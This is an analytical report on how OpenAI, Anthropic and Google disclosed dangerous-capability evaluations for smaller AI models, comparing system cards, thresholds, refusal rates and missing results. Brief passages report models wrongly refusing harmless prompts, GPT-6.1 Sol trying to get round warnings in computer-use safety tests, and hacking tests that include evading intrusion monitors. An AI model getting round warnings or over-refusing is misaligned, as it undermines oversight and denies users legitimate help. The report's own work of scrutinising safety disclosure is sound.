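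On either reading, OpenAI asked the public to accept a comparison between two models without publishing the results for either, though the evidence does not show that it broke a rule over GPT-4o mini.

### Later versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI continued to update GPT-4o after August 2024 but appears to have published no new Preparedness ratings for that year's later versions. The October 2024 edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has the same four ratings as the August edition, but gives the number of METR's tasks as 86 instead of 77.

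Even the August card covered more than one version of GPT-4o. In an appendix, OpenAI tested whether the version then in use for text and the new voice version avoided unsafe answers, and both scored 0.99 in text. It did not report the four capability ratings separately for each version.

After that, readers had to look for information in the documentation of other models. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI noted that its comparison figures for GPT-4o came from the latest version and might differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI also mentioned in that card, in a note introducing some test results, that GPT-4o had since received instruction-hierarchy training. The updates may well have been too small to affect any rating, but OpenAI did not publish the measurements that would show this.

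### Small models that did get ratings

OpenAI disclosed more about its small reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. In September 2024, two months after releasing GPT-4o mini, it published one system card covering both o1-mini and the larger o1-preview. It published a separate card for o3-mini on 31 January 2025.

OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium on autonomy, which OpenAI attributed to better coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability required for a high rating.

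o3-mini, a small model, reached a new level of risk in this category before any of OpenAI's larger models, including o1. Had OpenAI assumed that o3-mini could do nothing its larger models could not, it would have missed the change. The case shows that developers can't rely on a "mini" label instead of testing, though it is not an exact parallel to GPT-4o mini, because o3-mini belonged to a newer generation than o1, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o came out about two months apart.

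OpenAI also gave o3-mini the same ratings after mitigations as before them, "to err on the side of caution", so safeguards did not lower the model's risk ratings. In the GPT-4o mini post, by contrast, OpenAI mainly cited safeguards.

Some of the o3-mini results came from a slightly earlier version of the model. OpenAI named that version and said it had used it for outside red teaming (in which people try to provoke harmful answers) and two persuasion studies with human participants. It ran all other tests on the released model. OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations remained valid because both versions had the same base model and the final one added only "small incremental post training improvements".

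This explanation is incomplete because post-training can raise abilities considerably, and OpenAI published no measurement showing that these improvements were small. But readers can see which results OpenAI carried over and on what assumption, and they can compare where the two models sit in the same training process. For GPT-4o mini, readers had only a statement about shared safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed much more about its small reasoning models than about GPT-4o mini. The most likely explanation is that it published more when it was using a new method that might raise capabilities, whatever the size of the model. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI wrote that training models to reason could increase risks that stem from "heightened intelligence". This priority is sensible, but it leaves open how much a conventionally trained model could improve before OpenAI would disclose as much about it.

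### GPT-4.1 gets no card

That question came up in April 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), also carried by AllSides (2025), quotes OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would therefore not get a separate card. OpenAI had not given this reason for GPT-4o mini, for which it had at least indicated that a card was coming.

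Amdo's statement makes sense if "frontier" means OpenAI's best overall, since its reasoning models were ahead. It makes less sense for particular skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In its launch post for GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred the new model's websites over GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

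Coding ability directly affects cybersecurity and autonomy risk. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low in both categories, but GPT-4o was much weaker at coding than GPT-4.1, so those ratings could not simply be carried over. A comparison with o3-mini, which had already reached medium on autonomy, would have been more convincing. If OpenAI made one, it did not publish it in a system card.

In the same month, OpenAI published a joint card for two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It was the first card under a revised Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI reported that neither model reached the high threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Model size therefore does not explain why the full-sized GPT-4.1 had no published conclusions on dangerous capabilities.

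### OpenAI's smaller models in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was routinely publishing ratings for smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI treated all three as having high capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August, it published another document explaining that it tests capabilities with the models set to maximum reasoning effort.

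The next generation had a more powerful flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with Sol now the name of the cheaper alternative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and added an appendix on them to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Here OpenAI printed the thresholds beside the scores, as it had not done for GPT-4o. These are the biology results:

| Test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
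|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Practical know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Both models passed two of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated both as high in this domain. It then tested GPT-6 Sol for the next level, critical, and found it below the thresholds. It did not run these tests on Luna, on the grounds that Luna had scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the high level.

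OpenAI could have made essentially the same argument for GPT-4o mini. This time it named the reference model, measured the small model on the easier tests and published the reference model's results on the harder ones. The argument still assumes that a model that does worse on the easier tests will also do worse on the harder ones. The same appendix gives some reason for caution, because GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the larger Astra on two of the four critical-level tests. The margins were tiny (0.534 against 0.528 in one case) and could be due to chance, and both models were below the thresholds.

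OpenAI has continued to document changes to these models. Its update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026, includes sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade of GPT-6 Sol, is a harder case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches Astra in agentic coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. According to OpenAI safety figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, the model failed 4.3% of a set of computer-use safety tests, down from 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol, and tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. These are large improvements in behaviour, but like the mitigations of 2024, they do not show what an attacker could do with the model.

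The choice of reference model matters for cybersecurity because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol high and Astra critical. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol is an upgrade of GPT-6 Sol but is close to Astra in general coding, so neither rating can safely be applied to it without cyber tests of its own.

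## What did Anthropic disclose for the Claude 3.5 models?

Anthropic published more about the Claude 3.5 models than OpenAI did about GPT-4o mini. It tested both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities before release and described the tests in two addenda to the Claude 3 model card. But it published no scores from these tests and no dangerous-capability results for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

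### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024

Anthropic based its safety argument for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on compute. In the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, it wrote that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" at which the company would run the full evaluation protocol in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it had for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic could not point to a stronger model that had already passed its tests, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Opus, until then the company's most capable model, while running faster and costing less. Anthropic said it wrote an addendum rather than a new card because the model was an evolution of the Claude 3 family.

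The lower price and higher speed suggest a smaller model than Opus, but they don't show whether its effective compute was below 4x. Effective compute also reflects the better methods that presumably allowed a cheaper model to outperform Opus.

Anthropic tested the model anyway, saying that it still had a lot to learn about evaluations and how often to run them, and that regular testing would help it refine its methods for more capable models. For CBRN weapons, it ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a practice system. For autonomy, it tested whether the model could write code of a software engineer's quality that passed tests set in advance. For Opus, it had instead used five tasks,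 such as writing a worm.

Anthropic also set numerical "thresholds of concern" in each domain before testing. These were early warnings, so a model that crossed one would be near ASL-3 but might not have reached it. If a model crossed one, Anthropic planned to convene a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluations and outside experts to decide whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger safeguards. That is a sensible way to use a quick test, but it left the consequence to the council's judgement, and Anthropic did not publish the thresholds.

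Anthropic took some care to account for refusals. For Opus, it had tested a version that refused less often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it measured how often the model refused on each topic, then used internal research techniques to obtain answers without refusals. From these results it estimated how the model would have performed if trained only to be helpful. It acknowledged that the estimate could be too low, because a model with safety training may hedge its answers on worrying topics even when it does not refuse. It did not describe the techniques or say how much difference they made.

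Anthropic reported in three sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in areas relevant to risk, that the gains were consistent with its incremental training and elicitation techniques, and that the model did not exceed the thresholds. Anthropic therefore classified it as ASL-2. Readers can't tell how far below the thresholds the model scored or in which domain it had improved most.

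Earlier in the same document, Anthropic reported a score on an internal coding evaluation that it described as similar to the autonomy test. The model had to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project, typically by editing three or four files, and then pass tests it could not see. It solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus. This increase is the best evidence in the addendum of how much the autonomy results changed. Because Anthropic published a pass rate for much the same kind of work, it is also hard to justify the missing autonomy score on grounds of secrecy.

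### The upgraded Sonnet in October 2024

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published on 22 October 2024, describes tests of the upgraded Sonnet in the same three domains, with some additions. For CBRN, Anthropic set new baselines and had people probe the model by hand. Its hacking challenges covered flaws in compiled programs, reverse engineering, cryptography, websites and networks. For autonomy, it again used software engineering tasks, such as submitting a code change that satisfied a set of tests. Anthropic said it had improved its threat models, techniques and elicitation since previous releases.

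The model was more capable in every domain. It did better on tests of CBRN knowledge and skills, solved more hacking challenges of certain types, and was better at the software engineering tasks. Anthropic judged that it did not require ASL-3 safeguards "at this time".

In October, Anthropic was more specific than in June about where the model had improved, but less specific about the standard it applied. It did not mention any thresholds set in advance or explain how it had handled refusals in the capability tests. The finding could mean that the model stayed below a fixed number, or that staff looked at the results and were not worried. The missing figures mattered more than in June because this was the second release in a row with gains in risk-relevant areas.

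Anthropic did publish refusal rates. The upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts in a standard dataset, down from 96.4% for the original. The rate of wrongly refusing harmless prompts in that dataset also fell, from 11.0% to 5.3%. These figures concern general toxicity rather than help with weapons, but they are a reason not to assume that an upgraded model's safeguards are as strong as the original's.

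The US government's AI Safety Institute provided more detail in a report on the upgraded model, published on 19 November, four weeks after the release (US AISI, 2024). The report included an analysis of the model's cyber capabilities and tests of how well its safeguards withstood attack.

### Did computer use create a new kind of risk?

The upgraded Sonnet could also operate a computer by interpreting screenshots and proposing mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic therefore had to consider whether this ability created catastrophic risks that its existing tests would miss. It concluded that its threat models and evaluations still covered the risks, and gave three arguments that it described as preliminary.

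The skill was still weak. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks such as work in office programs and web applications, the model succeeded in 14.9% of tasks using only screenshots and the standard limit of 15 steps. With a better prompt and up to 50 steps, it succeeded in 22%, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic therefore raised the success rate by almost half without further training, which suggests that an argument based on the skill being weak could quickly become outdated.

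Anthropic argued that computer use would probably not add much to extreme CBRN risk unless the model also did well enough on the tests of knowledge and skills. This seems right, because a model that can't explain how to make a pathogen does not become dangerous by learning to fill in an order form. But the argument depends entirely on the model's results on those tests, which had just improved and which Anthropic did not publish.

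In cybersecurity, Anthropic thought that computer use added little to what attackers could already do with existing tools. It accepted that novices might use the model to run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but believed that people who needed this much automation would probably lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the model could supply some of that knowledge. The risk depends on the user's knowledge combined with what the model can supply, and assessing that would require the hacking scores.

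In its argument about autonomy, Anthropic treated software engineering as a precursor, because a model that cannot do it reliably probably can't do the dangerous things that depend on it. Computer use did not seem to be "on the critical path" to better software engineering, so Anthropic thought its coding tests could still rule out ASL-3.

Whether this works depends on the danger being considered. In the policy it had adopted a week earlier, Anthropic based its autonomy threshold on AI research, where coding matters much more than navigating web pages. But for the Claude 3 model card, it had tested for autonomous replication, which would probably require a model to open accounts and pay for services, often on websites designed for people. Anthropic's testers listed mass account creation among the possible abuses of computer use, along with mass content distribution, evading age checks and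 abusive form filling. They did not consider any of these risks imminent.

Anthropic's overall conclusion was probably correct for October 2024, given the success rate of 15% to 22%. The company said it would research threat models and evaluations further as the skill developed.

### What happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Anthropic stated twice in the October addendum that both new models had undergone "comprehensive testing for potential risks in biological, cybersecurity, and autonomous behavior domains". It ended the safety section by saying that "these models did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its policy.

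The two statements are compatible if Anthropic voluntarily ran a wide range of tests but left out some steps of the protocol, such as writing a Capability Report. The wording is still confusing, because the policy Anthropic had just adopted required a "comprehensive assessment" when a trigger was met. A reader who knew the policy could easily take "comprehensive testing" to mean that both models had undergone that assessment.

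Anthropic disclosed less about Claude 3.5 Haiku than about the upgraded Sonnet. In its detailed description of the dangerous-capability tests, it said it had run them on the upgraded Sonnet, and it reported results only for that model. It did not assign Haiku a safety level anywhere in the addendum. It did report how Haiku scored on ordinary benchmarks, how often it refused toxic prompts, and how it responded when testers tried to make it break the company's usage policy. In those tests, Haiku was less likely to produce harmful answers than Claude 3 Haiku, particularly in languages other than English. Anthropic said it had tested Haiku on biology, cyberattack and autonomy, but it did not report what it found.

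Anthropic probably had a good case for releasing Haiku. Haiku scored lower than the upgraded Sonnet on every capability benchmark where the addendum reports both scores, so if the upgraded Sonnet did not need ASL-3 safeguards, Haiku very likely didn't either.

The original Sonnet would have been a worse reference model than the upgraded one, because Haiku outperformed it on the internal coding evaluation that resembled the autonomy test, solving 74% of the problems against 64%. Haiku's knowledge also extended to July 2024, three months later than either Sonnet's, so it was not simply a smaller copy of them. If Anthropic was relying on the upgraded Sonnet's results, it could have said so in a sentence or two, but it left readers to work out the argument themselves.

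### Do the dates fit what Anthropic said about its triggers?

In June, Anthropic mentioned only the compute trigger when it explained why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need the full protocol. Its policy at the time also required an evaluation every three months. Anthropic had released Opus, with its test results, in early March, about three and a half months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the three months ran from the Opus tests, an evaluation was due before the June release, and Anthropic was wrong to describe its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "not formally required".

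The statement also holds on some readings. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2024 that it re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning. If it had re-tested Opus that spring, the three months would have started again, but it does not appear to have published such a re-test. The clause was also unclear. As quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it applied "during model training and fine-tuning", so it was arguably a rule for monitoring models rather than a condition for releasing them. A commenter on the May post had already asked whether it applied only after training.

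The June tests may also have been the evaluation that Anthropic's policy required every three months. If so, Anthropic complied with its policy but wrongly described the tests as voluntary.

Anthropic later reported, on 15 October 2024, that it had completed its "most recent evaluations" three days after the three-month interval ended, but it did not name the model. If it meant the June tests, it regarded them as subject to the time clause, contrary to what it had implied in the addendum. If it instead meant a later round, perhaps on the upgraded Sonnet, it was evidently testing on a roughly three-month schedule, which the earlier rounds may also have followed.

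When Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, the new policy was a week old and the interval had grown to six months. The table shows how much depends on the starting point. It uses release dates because Anthropic did not publish when it completed its tests.

| Release | Counted from | Time elapsed | Time clause | Evaluation due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June | Claude 3 Opus, early March | About 3.5 months | Three months (2023 policy) | Yes |
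| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June | A re-test of Opus in the spring, if there was one | Under 3 months | Three months (2023 policy) | No |
| Upgraded Sonnet, 22 October | Claude 3 Opus, early March | Over 7 months | Six months (2024 policy) | Yes |
| Upgraded Sonnet, 22 October | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | About 4 months | Six months (2024 policy) | No |
| Upgraded Sonnet, 22 October | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | About 4 months | Three months (2023 policy, replaced on 15 October) | Yes, by 20 September |

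Anthropic's claim that the October models did not trigger the full protocol is wrong if Opus was the last model to get a comprehensive assessment. The June addendum supports that reading, because it distinguishes the tests Anthropic ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the full protocol it had run on Opus. However, Anthropic's policy updates page lists both models under past capability assessments, which supports counting the June tests as a comprehensive assessment. If they do count, the claim is correct. It would also be correct if Anthropic ran another comprehensive assessment in the summer or autumn without publishing it.

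The policy change gave Anthropic more time. If we count from June, the old clause would have required an evaluation by 20 September, while the new one would not have required an assessment until December. Anthropic presumably did much of its testing of the October models while the old clause still applied.

The compute trigger is not much use for judging the upgraded Sonnet. Both versions had the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic improved the model mainly through post-training. The 2024 policy covered such gains under its time clause.

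None of this establishes that Anthropic broke its policy. Even on the least favourable reading, the new policy gave the company about a month to do a comprehensive assessment after finding that one was due, and Anthropic said it had tested the upgraded Sonnet thoroughly before release. But its statement that the model had not met a trigger may have been inaccurate. Anthropic could have settled that question by publishing the date of its last comprehensive assessment and naming the model it had assessed.

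### The lapses Anthropic reported

The late evaluation was one of four lapses that Anthropic described in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. Anthropic said it had used the extra three days to improve its elicitation, and it blamed the delay partly on an ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval.

A second lapse concerned the autonomy tests. The 2023 policy listed five placeholder tasks, which Anthropic had since replaced with tasks it considered a better measure of a model's ability to do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment for this change.

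Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, but Anthropic said it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes looking for weaknesses in the company's evaluations, corrected this in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The employee said there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. By this account, Anthropic's confidence rested instead on the distance between the models' scores and the thresholds, which it had left out of the June addendum.

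The remaining lapse was that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the 6x safety margin that its 2023 policy called for. It could not predict the margin with confidence using its existing methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

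This is a more serious admission than a three-day delay, because a threshold gives useful warning only if the developer knows roughly how far it is below the dangerous level. In its shorter public announcement on the same day, Anthropic mentioned the other three lapses but not the missing margin.

Anthropic did not report skipping any evaluation entirely. This is some evidence in its favour on the question of dates, although the company was reviewing itself. It also deserves credit for publishing the list of problems, since outsiders could not have discovered most of them.

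### The fuller report on Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic had already published more about an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. In May 2024 it released an evaluation report on that model, adapted from one it had given its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. In the *Reflections* post, Anthropic said it tried to specify worrying test results in advance so that outsiders could follow its reasoning, and because a clear commitment made it harder for commercial pressure to weaken its standards. A month later, it set thresholds of concern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in advance but kept them private.

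The numbers Anthropic published for Opus prompted a dispute over whether it had weakened its standard. In its report, Anthropic treated success on half of the five autonomy tasks as a "yellow line", meaning a score beyond which it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that the 2023 policy had made the same score the definition of ASL-3, and that Anthropic had therefore quietly weakened its standard. Another commenter pointed out that the policy's definition referred to a broad class of tasks, of which the five were only examples. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but had either chosen a poor yellow line or come to regard the five tasks as easy ones without explaining this, and the critic accepted the correction.

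This exchange was useful because outsiders checked an accusation against published figures, rejected most of it and identified a smaller problem that remained. They could not have done this for either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

More disclosure has drawbacks. When a commenter on the *Reflections* post asked for details of Anthropic's internal policy on reporting violations, an employee replied that reviewing internal documents for release takes time and that readers may seize on a misinterpretation. The employee also said the company was already reporting safety evaluations to the US government. Those are fair reasons not to release every internal document, but they apply less to adding a few scores and thresholds to an addendum that Anthropic was already publishing.

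### Claude Haiku 4.5 gets its own card

A year after Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic published a separate *System Card* (2025) for its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that it had done less testing than for its larger models because Haiku belonged to a smaller class. It aimed only to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and it relied on automated tests, without trials with human participants or sessions with expert testers. It gave lower priority to tests on which models already scored too highly for the results to be informative. Government partners did not test the model before release because it was "not considered a frontier model".

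Anthropic reported the results beside those of larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2:

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Biological sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Interpreting figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
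| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems (threshold 50%) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The smaller model, Haiku, beat Sonnet 4 on the first long-form virology task, on interpreting figures, and on one part of a test of evading companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic discussed the virology and DNA results. It attributed the virology score mainly to the part on designing sequences, and pointed out that Haiku had done badly on the same part of the second virology task. It concluded that the model was not reliably good at this work, and that the results taken together ruled out ASL-3.

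That judgement is open to dispute. Calling 36.6% "well below" a threshold of 50% is generous, and Anthropic referred readers to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card for the biology thresholds. But readers can see where the comparison with Sonnet 4 is strong and where it is weak. Anthropic also tested several versions of Haiku, including some trained only to be helpful, and reported the highest-scoring one to better estimate the model's upper limit.

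The card shows that a developer can publish useful results for a small model without running the same tests on it as on a flagship model. If Anthropic did test Claude 3.5 Haiku in all three domains in 2024, it had the results to produce a similar table.

Anthropic has also become more explicit about when it will apply one model's evidence to another. It based its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) mainly on Claude Opus 4 and stated conditions under which the report would cover later models. It found that Opus 4.1 met these conditions but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small Haiku 4.5 did not.

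In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. It treated Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it used for Claude Opus 4.8. For cyber risk, it reported five capability evaluations of Opus 5 itself and outside testing.

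## What did Google disclose for Gemini 2.0 Flash?

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash four months after first releasing the model. In it, Google said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results or conclusion. Anthropic had at least stated its conclusion about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google published one relevant set of scores, on cyberattack capabilities, in a separate research paper.

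### Four months without a model card

Google released the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, published the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The length of the delay depends on which stage of the release we count from.

| Step | Date | Days until the card |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental release | 11 December 2024 | 125 |
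| Google drops the "experimental" label in its consumer app | 30 January 2025 | 75 |
| General release for developers | 5 February 2025 | 69 |
| TechCrunch reports that the card is missing | 3 April 2025 | 12 |

Users of GPT-4o mini, by comparison, waited 21 days for the GPT-4o system card that OpenAI had cited.

In the December launch post, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described "an exploratory and gradual approach" to safety, with safety training, trusted testers, outside experts and "extensive risk assessments". An internal review committee helped identify risks, and Google used Gemini 2.0 itself to generate safety tests and training data. They discussed two specific risks, that users might reveal private information to a prototype assistant and that attackers might hijack a browser agent through instructions hidden in a web page. Neither is among the severe harms covered by Google's Frontier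 Safety Framework. The post does not mention the framework, biological weapons or whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Google promoted Gemini 2.0 as a basis for agents, which made these questions more pressing. The model could call Google Search and run code. Project Mariner, a browser agent built on Gemini 2.0, scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of real web tasks. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an explanation of why it thought computer use did not create new catastrophic risks. Google limited Mariner to trusted testers and had it ask for confirmation before a purchase, but offered no comparable argument about catastrophic risk.

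The February announcement added little. Google (2025) said it had trained the 2.0 models partly by having Gemini critique its own responses, and that it was using automated attacks to look for weaknesses such as following hidden instructions. It had published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework the day before, but did not mention it in this post either.

### What is in the card?

The card is six pages long and covers training data, hardware, benchmark scores, intended uses and safety. Its only information on dangerous capabilities is the item "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" in a list of pre-release testing. The other items include human and automated red teaming, and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run to inform the release decision.

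Google did not name the domains it had tested, describe the tests, or give any scores or thresholds. It also did not say that the model was below the framework's Critical Capability Levels. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council approved the release, but this does not establish that the model was below those levels, because the 2024 framework allowed Google to deploy a model that had reached one if it added suitable safeguards.

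Stating the conclusions would have taken little space, because that version of the framework had only seven levels, across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The two cybersecurity levels, for example, were the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and the ability to help an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack. Readers would have learned much more from a seven-row table marking each level "reached" or "not reached" than from the item in the list.

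It is also unclear which version of the framework Google used for testing. The card links to version 2.0, which Google DeepMind dates to 4 February 2025, but only version 1.0 had been published when the experimental model came out in December. Google may have tested the December model under version 1.0, the February model under version 2.0, or both. The card's phrase "prior to release" could refer to either release.

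Google was more forthcoming about ordinary content safety, where it reported changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | -1.0% | Fewer policy violations |
| Answers in several languages | -1.0% | Fewer policy violations |
| Answers about images | +1.5% | More policy violations |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | None | No change |

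These are absolute changes, and Google did not give the underlying rates, so a fall of one percentage point could be from 2% to 1% or from 20% to 19%. Google said that violations in answers about images remained low overall, but gave no figure for them. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests, such as "Do I sound Italian?" The card has no information on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash can help someone break into a computer network.

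The safety case for Gemini 2.0 Flash had to rest on tests of that model, because Google had not already tested a stronger one whose results could fill the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of the benchmarks in the card, so results for 1.5 Pro could not serve as an upper limit. The larger Gemini 2.0 Pro came later and, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards and their dates, never got beyond an experimental release.

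### One technical report per model family

At the top of the card, Google said its policy was to publish a card with essential information for each model, one detailed technical report for each model family, and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences".

This is reasonable because models in the same family share much of their design and training, and one careful report may be more useful than several thin ones. But the policy does not require the report to come out with the first model in the family, or specify how long the "regular" interval is. In the 2.0 Flash card, Google did not refer readers to a report of either kind on the 2.0 models.

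The boundaries of a model family were also loose. A day later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) described that model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series". Google planned to publish its next technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". If a family can include later generations, people may use its first model for months before the family's report appears.

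### The experimental-release argument

TechCrunch reported on 3 April that neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had a model card, although Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019 (summarised in Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, and that Google used such releases to gather feedback. She said Google had already done safety testing on the model and would publish its card when it became generally available.

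This argument has some merit, because a card describes one version of a model and can mislead readers if the developer replaces that version a few weeks later. Google replaced the December version of 2.0 Flash in February with a generally available update that had better benchmark results. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick also announced higher rate limits for the general release, which suggests that developers could make less use of the experimental version. If Google had tested the model properly before each release, a late card would not have made the model more dangerous.

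But this argument could justify a delay for 2.0 Flash only until 5 February, when Google invited developers to build production applications with the model. Google had still not published a card when TechCrunch's article appeared 57 days later. Doshi was explaining why 2.5 Pro had no card, and her explanation implied that 2.0 Flash should already have had one.

The argument is also weaker than it looks for the first eight weeks, because Gemini users around the world could select the experimental model, and someone looking for help with an attack would get the same answers whatever the label. If a model changes often, its developer can put a version date on the card and revise it later. Google did much the same on 16 April, less than two weeks after Doshi's explanation. It published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro while the model was still a preview, which showed that it did not need to wait for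 general availability.

### The critics and Google's reply

Most of the public criticism that April was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model before release and was only late in reporting the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made the more exact complaint that the safety reports companies had volunteered to produce were not keeping pace with their releases.

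Bankston's complaint about timing applies even more clearly to 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. The case that Google broke a promise is weaker, because 2.0 Flash may not have been powerful enough to fall under the White House commitments.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline, so their wording supports Google on timing. Google's claim is weaker on the Seoul pledge to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. In December, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu mentioned external experts without naming them or describing what the experts had tested, and the April card does not mention outside testers. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested 2.5 Pro, the spokesperson's statement did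 not answer the question.

The dispute continued after Google published the 2.5 Pro card. Bankston called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a "race to the bottom". Dataconomy (2025) reported that Google had not yet released a report for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash either, though a spokesperson said one was coming soon. Thomas Woodside, another critic quoted there, hoped Google would start to publish more often and include evaluations of models it had not yet deployed publicly. That would reduce the need to argue over what counts as a release.

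### The cyber results Google published elsewhere

Google researchers had published dangerous-capability results for 2.0 Flash before the dispute. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., March 2025) reported tests of the experimental version on 50 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

The researchers first identified the bottlenecks in cyberattacks, then chose challenges that tested the skills needed to overcome them. One group of challenges, for example, required the model to avoid setting off software that monitors a computer for intruders. The challenges came from a private library owned by the company Pattern Labs, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers ran the model with two sets of agent software, Google's and Pattern Labs', to check that the results did not depend on one set-up.

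| Difficulty | Challenges solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (simplest) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% |
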